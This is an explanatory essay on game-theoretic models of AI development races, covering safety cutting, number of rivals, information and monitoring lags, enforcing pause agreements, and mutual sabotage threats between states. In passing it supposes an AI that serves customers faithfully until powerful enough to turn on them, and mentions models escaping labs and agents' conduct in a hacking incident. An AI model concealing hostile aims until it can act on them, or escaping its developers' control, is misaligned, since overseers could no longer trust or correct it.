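- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. (This is the winner's advantage under another name.)
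- The number of teams is *n*.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, and one leads the other in capability by Δ. If both took the same precautions, the leader would win. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. So if the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win with a level just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

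(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If its lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, *e*, it chooses full safety. Otherwise it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2, that chance is 80% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5.

The leader wins in both cases. It runs these risks only because the second team would overtake it if it were more careful. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, and its payoff would be 1 and the second team's 0.5. Both would gain from an agreement to do this, but the second team would be tempted to break it, because winning with a safety level just under 0.8 is worth more to it than 0.5.

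At an enmity of 1, the second team gets 0 with or without an agreement, so it has no reason to sign one. Lower enmity gives the weaker team a reason to want an agreement, and it also reduces the risk when there is none.

These teams would suffer the disaster themselves and know exactly how likely it is, yet they still reach a bad result, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### More teams, and what they know

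In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as the difference between full precautions and none.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
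|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row of the table. When every team has full information, this happens because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

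The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, a result that "Racing to the Precipice" calls surprising. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

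Both results have exceptions. If *µ* and enmity are both 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability, but 67% when they know each other's. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race, and the earlier model is the extreme case in which it always does. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, so races are usually safer. Public knowledge then tends to improve safety, because rivals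 who discover that they are far apart compete less.

In the paper's worked example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a team ahead by 0.1 (a tenth of the difference between full safety and none) wins about 65% of the time. Nobody knows whether the decisiveness of real AI development is above or below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to America's 40. The case shows how badly a country can misjudge a secretive rival, but it is weak evidence for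 the model, since building more of a known weapon is quite different from being the first to build a new one.

They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions may protect a rival who wins, and its own success depends partly on its rival's precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and both sides' tests equally dangerous, two states that know neither their own capability nor each other's choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's tests could cause a disaster. The exception is when full safety was already worthwhile.

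A large lead does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race riskier, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that paper. This fits the desperate laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model. People behaved somewhat like this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

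Sharing the discoveries themselves could have the opposite effect to news of a rival's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that publish every capability finding immediately. In this model, no lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and they slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late, leave out some of the research and also reach foreign rivals.

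Information about whether a rival has stopped can have a different effect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that developers in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other. If they can respond, a company that visibly stops may persuade its rival to stop too.

### Why more companies can mean more danger

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI brings doom. They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

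A contest much simpler than their model shows one reason why. Suppose a company's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. If *n* equal companies each do what is best for themselves, each spends (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its resources on speed. That is 33% each for two companies and 44% each for five. A company with no rivals has no reason to hurry.

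Part of a company's extra speed is wasted, because it would have won some of the time anyway. Raising its speed by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% against one equal rival and 0.9% against nine. The loss of safety does not grow in the same way as rivals are added, since a company's own precautions matter only if it wins.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can gain by committing to go slowly. If one of the two companies in the toy contest bound itself to spend 28% on speed instead of 33%, the other's best reply would be to drop to about 32%. The risk of disaster would fall from 33% to 30%, and the committed company would be about 1% better off, because its rival's reduction would make up for the advantage it gave up.

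A company can promise too much restraint. If it promised to spend just 20% on speed, it would be worse off than with no promise, because its rival would cut back only to 29%. The rival also gains more from the 28% promise (about 9%) than the company that makes it, so each would prefer the other to go first. Companies that care less about who wins can benefit from bigger promises. If each valued the other's safe success half as much as its own, they would spend 20% on speed without a promise, and the best promise would be about 12.5%.

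The promise must also be credible, since a rival that expects the company to break it has no reason to slow down. Even a binding promise may achieve little. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

In Gan's main example, a rule that binds every lab slows development and greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If the labs kept racing but each spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance would still be 53.6%.

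These figures depend heavily on assumptions, including the 75%, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also concludes that competition for the prize explains most of the racing, but he set the strength of that competition to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed. If labs hurry for another reason, such as overconfidence, he has wrongly attributed their speed to the prize.

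Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough companies in the market, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Each could benefit from a common rule but not from stopping alone.

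Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he argues that having two rivals is the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In this model, a catastrophe happens if the least restrained AI passes some unknown limit, even if its developer would have lost the race. Being less restrained than everyone else therefore always adds danger, but it has less effect on who wins when there are many rivals.

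The effect of adding players depends on how much they want to win. By Polborn's formula, going from two players to five weakens the incentive to be reckless by about a third if the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, but strengthens it by more than a quarter if the gain is ten times the loss. So a new entrant may do little harm if the players fear death much more than defeat, but a good deal if they would risk almost anything to win.

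An additional company may also be more reckless than the rest. In Polborn's model, all players end up with the same level of restraint, and the player who most wants to win determines how low that level has to be. The others match it because being more careful than the least careful player lowers their chance of winning without making anyone safer. This is worse than the unilateralist's curse, in which the cautious developers stay cautious.

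### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors study how the length of a race affects safety. In their model, teams need a certain number of rounds of development to win a prize. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignore them and risk a disaster that wipes out its own earnings. Teams copy strategies that work well for others, so the strategy that does better against an even mix of careful and reckless rivals tends to spread.

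In a short race, the prize matters more than anything a team earns along the way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which reckless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If payoffs are counted per unit of time, a prize of 1 is worth 1.5 to a reckless team, which gets it in two thirds of the time. Two careful teams share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two reckless teams get 0.75 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both teams do better when both are reckless if the risk of disaster is below 33%.

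A careful team facing an even mix of careful and reckless rivals gets 0.25 on average, because it loses to every reckless one. A reckless team gets 1.125 times its chance of avoiding disaster, which is more than 0.25 if the risk of disaster is below 78%. So when the risk is between 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though both teams would do better if both were careful. This would still be true if a disaster also destroyed the careful team's earnings, since a careful team that loses to a reckless one already gets nothing. It would matter if the team counted death as worse than losing.

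In a long race, teams depend on what they earn from their products in the meantime. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a market that teams share in proportion to their speed. Customers may find out that a team is unsafe and refuse to buy from it. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and customers catch an unsafe team half the time. Against an even mix of careful and unsafe rivals, a careful team then earns 1.4 a round on average. An unsafe team earns at most 1.35, even with no risk of disaster, so carefulness spreads. If customers catch unsafe teams only 10% of the time, unsafe behavior spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below about 56%.

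Han and co-authors conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. If the example with a 50% chance of being caught also carries a 10% risk of disaster, two reckless teams would earn 1.35 each, while two careful ones would earn only 1 each because they pay for precautions. Competition makes both teams careful, which lowers their joint earnings. But this calculation leaves out the harm that unsafe products do to customers and bystanders. Encouraging risk would therefore be terrible advice for an AI that might kill people who never bought it, though it may be good advice for a medical app that might fail to sell.

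No matter how good its current sales are, an AI company that expects to reach superintelligence within a couple of years has reason to treat the race as short, even though AI companies now have customers to lose, which makes the race look long.

### When safety sells

A commenter in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful in the real world. This is a fair criticism of the paper's 2013 model, in which safety always slows a team down and never helps it win.

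Building the objection into the model greatly reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose that no AI with a safety level below 0.5 works well enough to win. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.7, since its rival could beat it only by going below 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 30%. However, this reduction depends on commercial use exposing the kind of failure that leads to disaster. An AI that served its customers well until it was powerful enough to turn on them successfully would pass every commercial test before then.

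Competition can even make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release an AI now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, which can push both firms to release too soon. But if the firms' systems are similar and tests reveal little, each would like the other to release first and to learn from what goes wrong. Choi and colleagues find that both firms may then wait even though releasing would be better for them jointly. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage, which might be impossible with a superintelligence.

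A company's self-interest protects people best when the harm falls on its paying customers. If an AI agent deletes a client's files or gives bad legal advice, the client can see what happened, demand compensation and switch to a competitor. The company therefore has a strong reason to prevent such failures, especially if a rival's product is more reliable.

Companies have a much weaker incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on strangers. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with AI may never learn which model the attacker used, and may not be a customer who could switch to another company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and that they can lose sales to less careful competitors if they hold back a model for more testing.

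Legal liability can make a company pay for some of these harms. Choi and colleagues calculate that the interests of a company without rivals match society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. If it keeps a quarter of the value its AI creates, it should pay for a quarter of the damage. But no company can pay more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would leave no courts to enforce liability.

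A catastrophe would kill the company's owners too, but like the engineer who thinks of quitting, they can remove only the danger they add themselves. Suppose rivals create a 20% risk of catastrophe whatever the company does, and the company's taking part would raise it to 22%. Staying out would lower the owners' risk by only 2 percentage points. If theirs were the only company and its work alone carried the 22% risk, stopping would remove all of it.

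Making the catastrophe worse doesn't help much either, because most of the extra loss would come from the rivals' 20%, which the owners face whether they take part or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect".

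## Keeping an agreement over time

A company that stops alone leaves its owners exposed to the danger its rivals create. If every company stopped, that danger would end, and some of their leaders say they would welcome this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement," according to Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange.

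Courts can enforce agreements within a country if its government wants them to. Rival states have no court above them, so they will keep an agreement only while it suits them.

### Hobbes's Fool

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took up this problem in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he would gain by it, especially if the gain would put him beyond other people's power. Hobbes replies that nobody can stay alive without allies, and that someone who breaks promises keeps his allies only as long as they fail to notice what he is like. He concludes that it is stupid to stake one's life on their mistakes, even if the gamble happens to succeed.

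This is a good argument against ordinary cheating. A company that secretly broke a limit on training to get a slightly better product would still need customers, suppliers and the goodwill of its government. The argument is much weaker against someone who expects to win so completely that he will never need an ally again. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give a country roughly that kind of victory. Hobbes considers the similar case of a rebel who seizes the throne, and says that the rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed and that his success would teach others to rebel. A developer who felt sure of controlling a superintelligence would reject both points.

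Hobbes relied on enforcement as well as this reply. He thought promises between people with reason to distrust each other are void until some power can make the punishment for breaking them outweigh the gain.

The twentieth-century philosopher David Gauthier tried to do without that power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his theory holds that self-interested people do best by becoming disposed to cooperate with anyone who has the same disposition. This works only if they can recognize one another. Suppose people face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and everyone else already has Gauthier's disposition. Two cooperators recognize each other with probability *p* and get 3 each; otherwise they distrust each other and get 2. A cheat fools a cooperator with probability *q* and gets 4, and otherwise gets 2. Cooperators average 2 + *p*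 and cheats average 2 + 2*q*, so cooperators do better only if they recognize each other more than twice as often as cheats fool them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, companies and countries may reveal their intentions more clearly than individuals do, because they often have to deliberate in public. But the entry also raises the question of why anyone would keep a visible intention once they would gain by dropping it. Gauthier's proposal requires people who can't drop such an intention, so it belongs with Parfit's psychological solutions.

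Repeated dealings give even a purely self-interested company a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose two companies play the same prisoner's dilemma over and over, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A company that cheats gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least 50%, a company can't expect to gain by cheating.

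Game theorists call that chance the shadow of the future. The more a company could gain by cheating once, the higher the chance of another round must be to deter it. If cheating once were worth 10, that chance would have to be at least 87.5%. If both companies know which round is the last, both will cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before therefore earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people often cooperate until a few rounds from the end. Even so, a developer who thinks superintelligence is months away and would end the competition for good has little future cooperation to lose by cheating.

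### A moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-maximizing companies would pace themselves without any government making them do so. Each company can change its speed at any moment, and can pause and start again. The model has four parts:

- Each company has a level of capability, which rises at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The higher of the two levels is the capability frontier.
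- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. It stands for how much capability the world can currently handle.
- While the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at a certain hazard rate. It ends both companies' profits for good, whichever of them is ahead.
- A company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate e^(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* is greater than *β*. Its own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less.

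With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, if one company raises its capability by 0.1, its profits rise by 22% and its rival's fall by about 10%. If both do so, both earn 11% more. Pacing here means moving along the threshold at half speed, which carries no risk. Pausing above the threshold is unsafe because the systems the companies have already built remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A company that races moves 0.5 faster than one that paces. If both race, this adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to the growth rate of each company's profits. If only one races, it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to its own growth rate. The hazard rate is the same in both cases, since one racer is enough to create all the danger. The gains of 0.5 and 1 are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. In general, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

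The table shows why the cutoffs matter. It assumes that the companies start level at the threshold, choose a speed once and keep it forever. Each entry is the present value of a company's future profits divided by its current profit rate, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard rate above the threshold.

| Hazard rate | Both pace | Race against a pacer | Both race | Pace against a racer |
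|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, each company would rather they both race than both pace. At 0.9, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.2, they are in an assurance game.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the companies react to each other. Below the lower cutoff, this changes little. There is no equilibrium in which both companies pace forever, because either can guarantee itself a better outcome by racing, whatever the other does.

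Between the cutoffs, the rival's response matters a great deal. At a hazard of 0.9, a company that speeds up gets 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing. If the rival sees the move and races too, the company gets 0.345, which is less than the 0.400 it would have got by continuing to pace. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens has no reason to slow down.

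A company on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 has a future worth 0.345 if it races from the start. If it instead slows down and lets its rival catch up, its future is worth 0.370 if the rival then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. So the leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same once it has caught up.

Above the upper cutoff, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. A leader on the threshold does better by pacing for a while, even against a rival that will never slow down, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead it loses. This result depends on one company being ahead, since only the leader's pace determines whether there is any danger. If two companies are level and one races, the other still cannot improve safety by slowing down.

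The threat to race after a breach is also less credible if the breach is small and discovered quickly. Both companies would then gain by forgiving it and going back to pacing, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear the consequences of a breach.

### Starting too late

In the model, companies have a reason to agree early. Suppose the two companies are level with each other but already above the threshold, with a hazard of 0.9. They can pause until safety catches up, but while they wait, the danger continues and their profits stop growing. By the formulas, pausing is better than racing only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Racing takes them that far in an eighth of a time unit, and beyond that point both would rather race forever.

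The distance is so short because, under a constant hazard, going further is no more dangerous than staying put. If the hazard instead starts at zero on the line and rises with distance, in a way that makes racing from the line just as unattractive as under a constant hazard, the companies would still turn back from roughly ten times as far. It matters a lot which kind of risk is more realistic if, as Amodei says, control is already lagging behind.

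Companies that cooperate might also choose something other than safety. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient companies take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This can happen, for example, with a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6. Each company accepts the other's risky turn because it will get its own. They keep their agreement, but everyone else bears a risk that pacing would have avoided.

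### Patience and safety research

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because companies give up less speed by pacing. If the threshold moves at 0.8 instead of 0.5, a company that stays on it gives up only 0.2 of its possible speed, and the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible if safety progresses at a tenth of racing speed or faster. Once safety progresses at more than 55% of racing speed, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

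Safety research contributes to restraint as well as to safety, but it can't always remove the temptation to race. If the hazard rises slowly enough with distance from the line, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing company.

Patience helps for a different reason. Racing gets more dangerous as the frontier gets further ahead of safety, and patient companies give more weight to those later dangers. Fudenberg and Koh summarize a rising hazard by its "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard. In one of their examples, with the same profits and half-speed safety, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises it to about 1.26, above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard, later dangers are no worse than early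 ones, and patience doesn't move the cutoffs.

### What a company can hide

In the analysis so far, each company sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use models internally before they release them, and outsiders may not know how good those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, *L*. A new capability stays hidden for that long, and only then starts to earn profits and create risk.

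A cheat can now race for *L* units of time before anyone notices. By then it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and if its rival responds by racing at the same speed, the lead is permanent. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term covers the period when the cheat's new capabilities are coming into use and its rival still has those of a pacer. The second covers the open race that follows. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345. As the lag grows, the value rises towards 0.417, the value of cheating if the rival never found out. It passes 0.400, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. Rivals can sustain pacing if they can see each other's progress sooner than that; otherwise, each should expect the other to cheat.

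A developer that cheats unnoticed for exactly 0.61 units of time gains a lead of about 0.3. Its profits are then 36% higher than if both developers had started racing together.

The longest lag that allows pacing depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | any |

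Companies need the most openness when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above a hazard of 1, a company prefers to pace if its rival does, even if nobody would ever catch it cheating. Patience also helps here, although it did not change the cutoffs. With a hazard of 0.9, the longest lag rises from 0.61 to 1.41 if the discount rate is 1.5, and falls to 0.29 if the discount rate is 6.

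The length of a 0.61 lag depends on the unit of time. If a unit were a year, the longest lag would be about seven months, but these companies would value a dollar due next year at only 5 cents, and a year of racing above the threshold would carry a 59% risk of disaster. If a unit were ten years, the longest lag would be about six years, and the companies would discount at 30% a year and face a hazard of 9% a year. The company in either case doesn't look much like Anthropic or OpenAI, so the number illustrates how the lag works but can't be used to estimate how quickly a real inspector has to report.

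Openness also cannot make companies pace themselves. Two companies that both expect a race can still end up in one, whatever the lag or the level of danger.

### When more openness hurts

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found a case in which faster news of a rival's stop makes an agreement harder to reach. In this case, stopping is permanent, the risk ends once both companies have stopped, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Each also suspects its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop.

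If the delay is very long, a company that stops can't expect the other to respond in time, so racing forever can sustain itself even when each company is sure the other is rational. In the paper's main example, this happens when news takes on average more than 15 units of time to arrive.

With some distrust the effect of openness is less simple. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. That may sound hopeless, but racing forever is so bad in this example (worth 1.2, against 10 if both stop at once) that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. The outcome then depends on the average delay:

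- Above about 2.3 units, the companies may both stop at once or both race forever. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would take too long to be worthwhile.
- Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, only a race to disaster is an equilibrium. Proof now comes quickly enough for each company to wait for it, so neither stops first.
- Below about 0.6 units, stopping first pays, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow.

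A weak inspection scheme could therefore be worse than none, at least between companies that barely trust each other. This result applies only to news that a rival has stopped. In the September model, news that a rival has secretly sped up always helps, because it gives a cheating company less time to build a lead.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. They name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had already done some work of this kind. In May 2026 it published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies were using internally, and in August it investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in a hacking incident. Anthropic has since committed to having evaluators inside the company.

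To support an agreement, an evaluator would have to measure how fast a company's capabilities were growing, as well as look for dangerous behaviour, and tell the company's rivals soon enough for them to respond. Even an evaluator with full access wouldn't help rivals learn of the progress any sooner if it could publish only after the model was released. The evaluator's reports would also have to leave out the methods behind the progress, or they would help rivals catch up.

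A company that is open about its work assures rivals that it isn't cheating, but it doesn't learn whether they are. If a rival can hide its progress for longer than the limit, the rival still gains by cheating, and the open company has no good reason to trust it.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. In the worked case, a racer pulls away from a pacer at half a unit of capability per unit of time, so an evaluator who can measure capability only to within 0.1 might miss a cheat for 0.2 units of time, a third of the allowed lag.

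Some proposals would therefore monitor computing power, which is easier to count because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects that satellites could easily spot a huge American project to build superintelligence. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the data centre or its records to find out, and Rendall and colleagues doubt whether states would accept the necessary monitoring.

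As algorithms improve, a limit on computing power would have to keep falling to remain equally strict. For example, if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after five years a fixed limit would allow work that originally needed 32 times as much. Computing limits are therefore probably better suited to supporting a pause of a few years than a permanent ban.

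### What the companies in the model know

The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers would have to agree on it, and each has an incentive to argue that its own next model is still below the line. A breach would also be harder to prove, because a company that crossed the line could say it had honestly misjudged where the line was. A rival that punished every doubtful case would start races by mistake, and one that excused them all would invite cheating. (Experiments on groups facing a shared loss have tested what happens when nobody knows where the threshold lies.)

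The analysis also assumes only two companies. With five, each has to watch four others, and if one cheats, the others must either let it pull ahead or punish it by abandoning the pace that was keeping everyone safe, which would start a general race.

The speed of safety progress is an input to the model, although real companies help determine it. The model therefore leaves out a free-rider problem. If one company paid for research that raised the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of pacing would rise by about 4% for both companies, including the one that paid nothing, so each would prefer that the other do the research. And if safety researchers need advanced systems to make progress, as Bostrom thinks they do near the end, holding back capabilities may also slow safety progress.

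Two other simplifications in the model have opposite effects on how easy restraint appears. First, a disaster costs the companies only their profits. Owners who also care about staying alive have more to lose, so Fudenberg and Koh expect pacing to be easier when companies count more of the harm. Second, no company ever wins the race. A company that gets ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can keep racing, which is why the threat to race can deter it. Hobbes's Fool was most interested in a prize that would put him beyond anyone's power to punish him. If the first superintelligence is such a prize, the company that wins it has no reason to fear a rival's threat to speed up later.

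### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

The threat of sabotage could work before anyone wins. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose it for states because they expect a voluntary moratorium to fail. Under such a moratorium, the great powers would halt their projects once tests showed dangerous abilities such as hacking. But their armed forces want those abilities, and without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. The three conclude that states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

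Their alternative, mutual assured AI malfunction, supplies that threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible attacks, from cyberattacks and tampering with models up to destroying data centres or the factories and suppliers that make AI chips. The paper argues that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it, and that states could deliberately increase both abilities.

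To stop a project, a rival must both detect it and disable it, so its chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone and succeeding at 4, and having its project wrecked by a rival at 2. Racing is then the better choice if the rival has less than a 50% chance of stopping it. A rival with a 70% chance of detecting the project, and a 70% chance of disabling it once detected, has only a 49% chance of stopping it, so the state still does slightly better by racing.

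This threat has one advantage over a threat to race, because successful sabotage slows the dangerous project, while a company that answers a breach by racing adds to the competition. It also doesn't matter how patient the cheat is, since the loss comes quickly.

The main objection is still that better security could defeat the milder attacks and leave only missiles, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call "dangerously unstable." Laboratories already have good reasons to improve their security, because they want to prevent theft and stop their own models from escaping. Better security was also one of the stated aims of Anthropic's delay in November 2026. These precautions would gradually remove a rival state's least dangerous way of enforcing restraint.

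The milder attacks might not work even now. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI project. A state that tried and failed would reveal its methods and give its rival a reason to hurry.

Mistakes are another danger, because a state has to act before it is certain. Suppose each of two states has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other is rushing to build superintelligence. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Both countries would probably survive a mistaken cyberattack, but they might not survive a mistaken missile strike on a nuclear power.

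## Short-term pressure on companies and governments

An organisation can race even though most of the people in it would prefer restraint. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, sketches how this could happen at an AI company. The safety team wants more time to test a model. But the company has promised the model to customers and reserved the computing power to run it, and the finance chief expects a delay to hurt the quarter's results. Everyone involved may dislike the risk, but a delay would make several of them miss their targets, and a slightly higher chance of catastrophe doesn't count against anybody's targets.

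A chief executive has more freedom, but only while they keep the job. If they refuse to launch a system and the board replaces them with someone who will, the refusal delays the launch only by the time it takes to find a successor.

### Who pays for waiting, and when

Most of the benefit of a delay goes to strangers, who will never know whether it saved them, while the losses fall on particular people, usually soon.

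| Pressure | Who bears the cost of waiting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Shareholders, and managers whose pay follows the share price | The day a listed company announces the delay |
| Computing already ordered | The company, then its lenders and shareholders | On the dates in its contracts |
| Staff equity | Employees who own shares | When they sell, or when a rival offers them more |
| Customers who can switch | The sales team, then the whole company | When a rival releases something better |
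| Release dates | The managers who promised them | At the end of the quarter |
| Elections | The party in power | At the next vote |
| Growth | Workers, savers and the treasury | Within a year or two |
| Military advantage | The armed forces and the people they protect | In the next conflict, if there is one |

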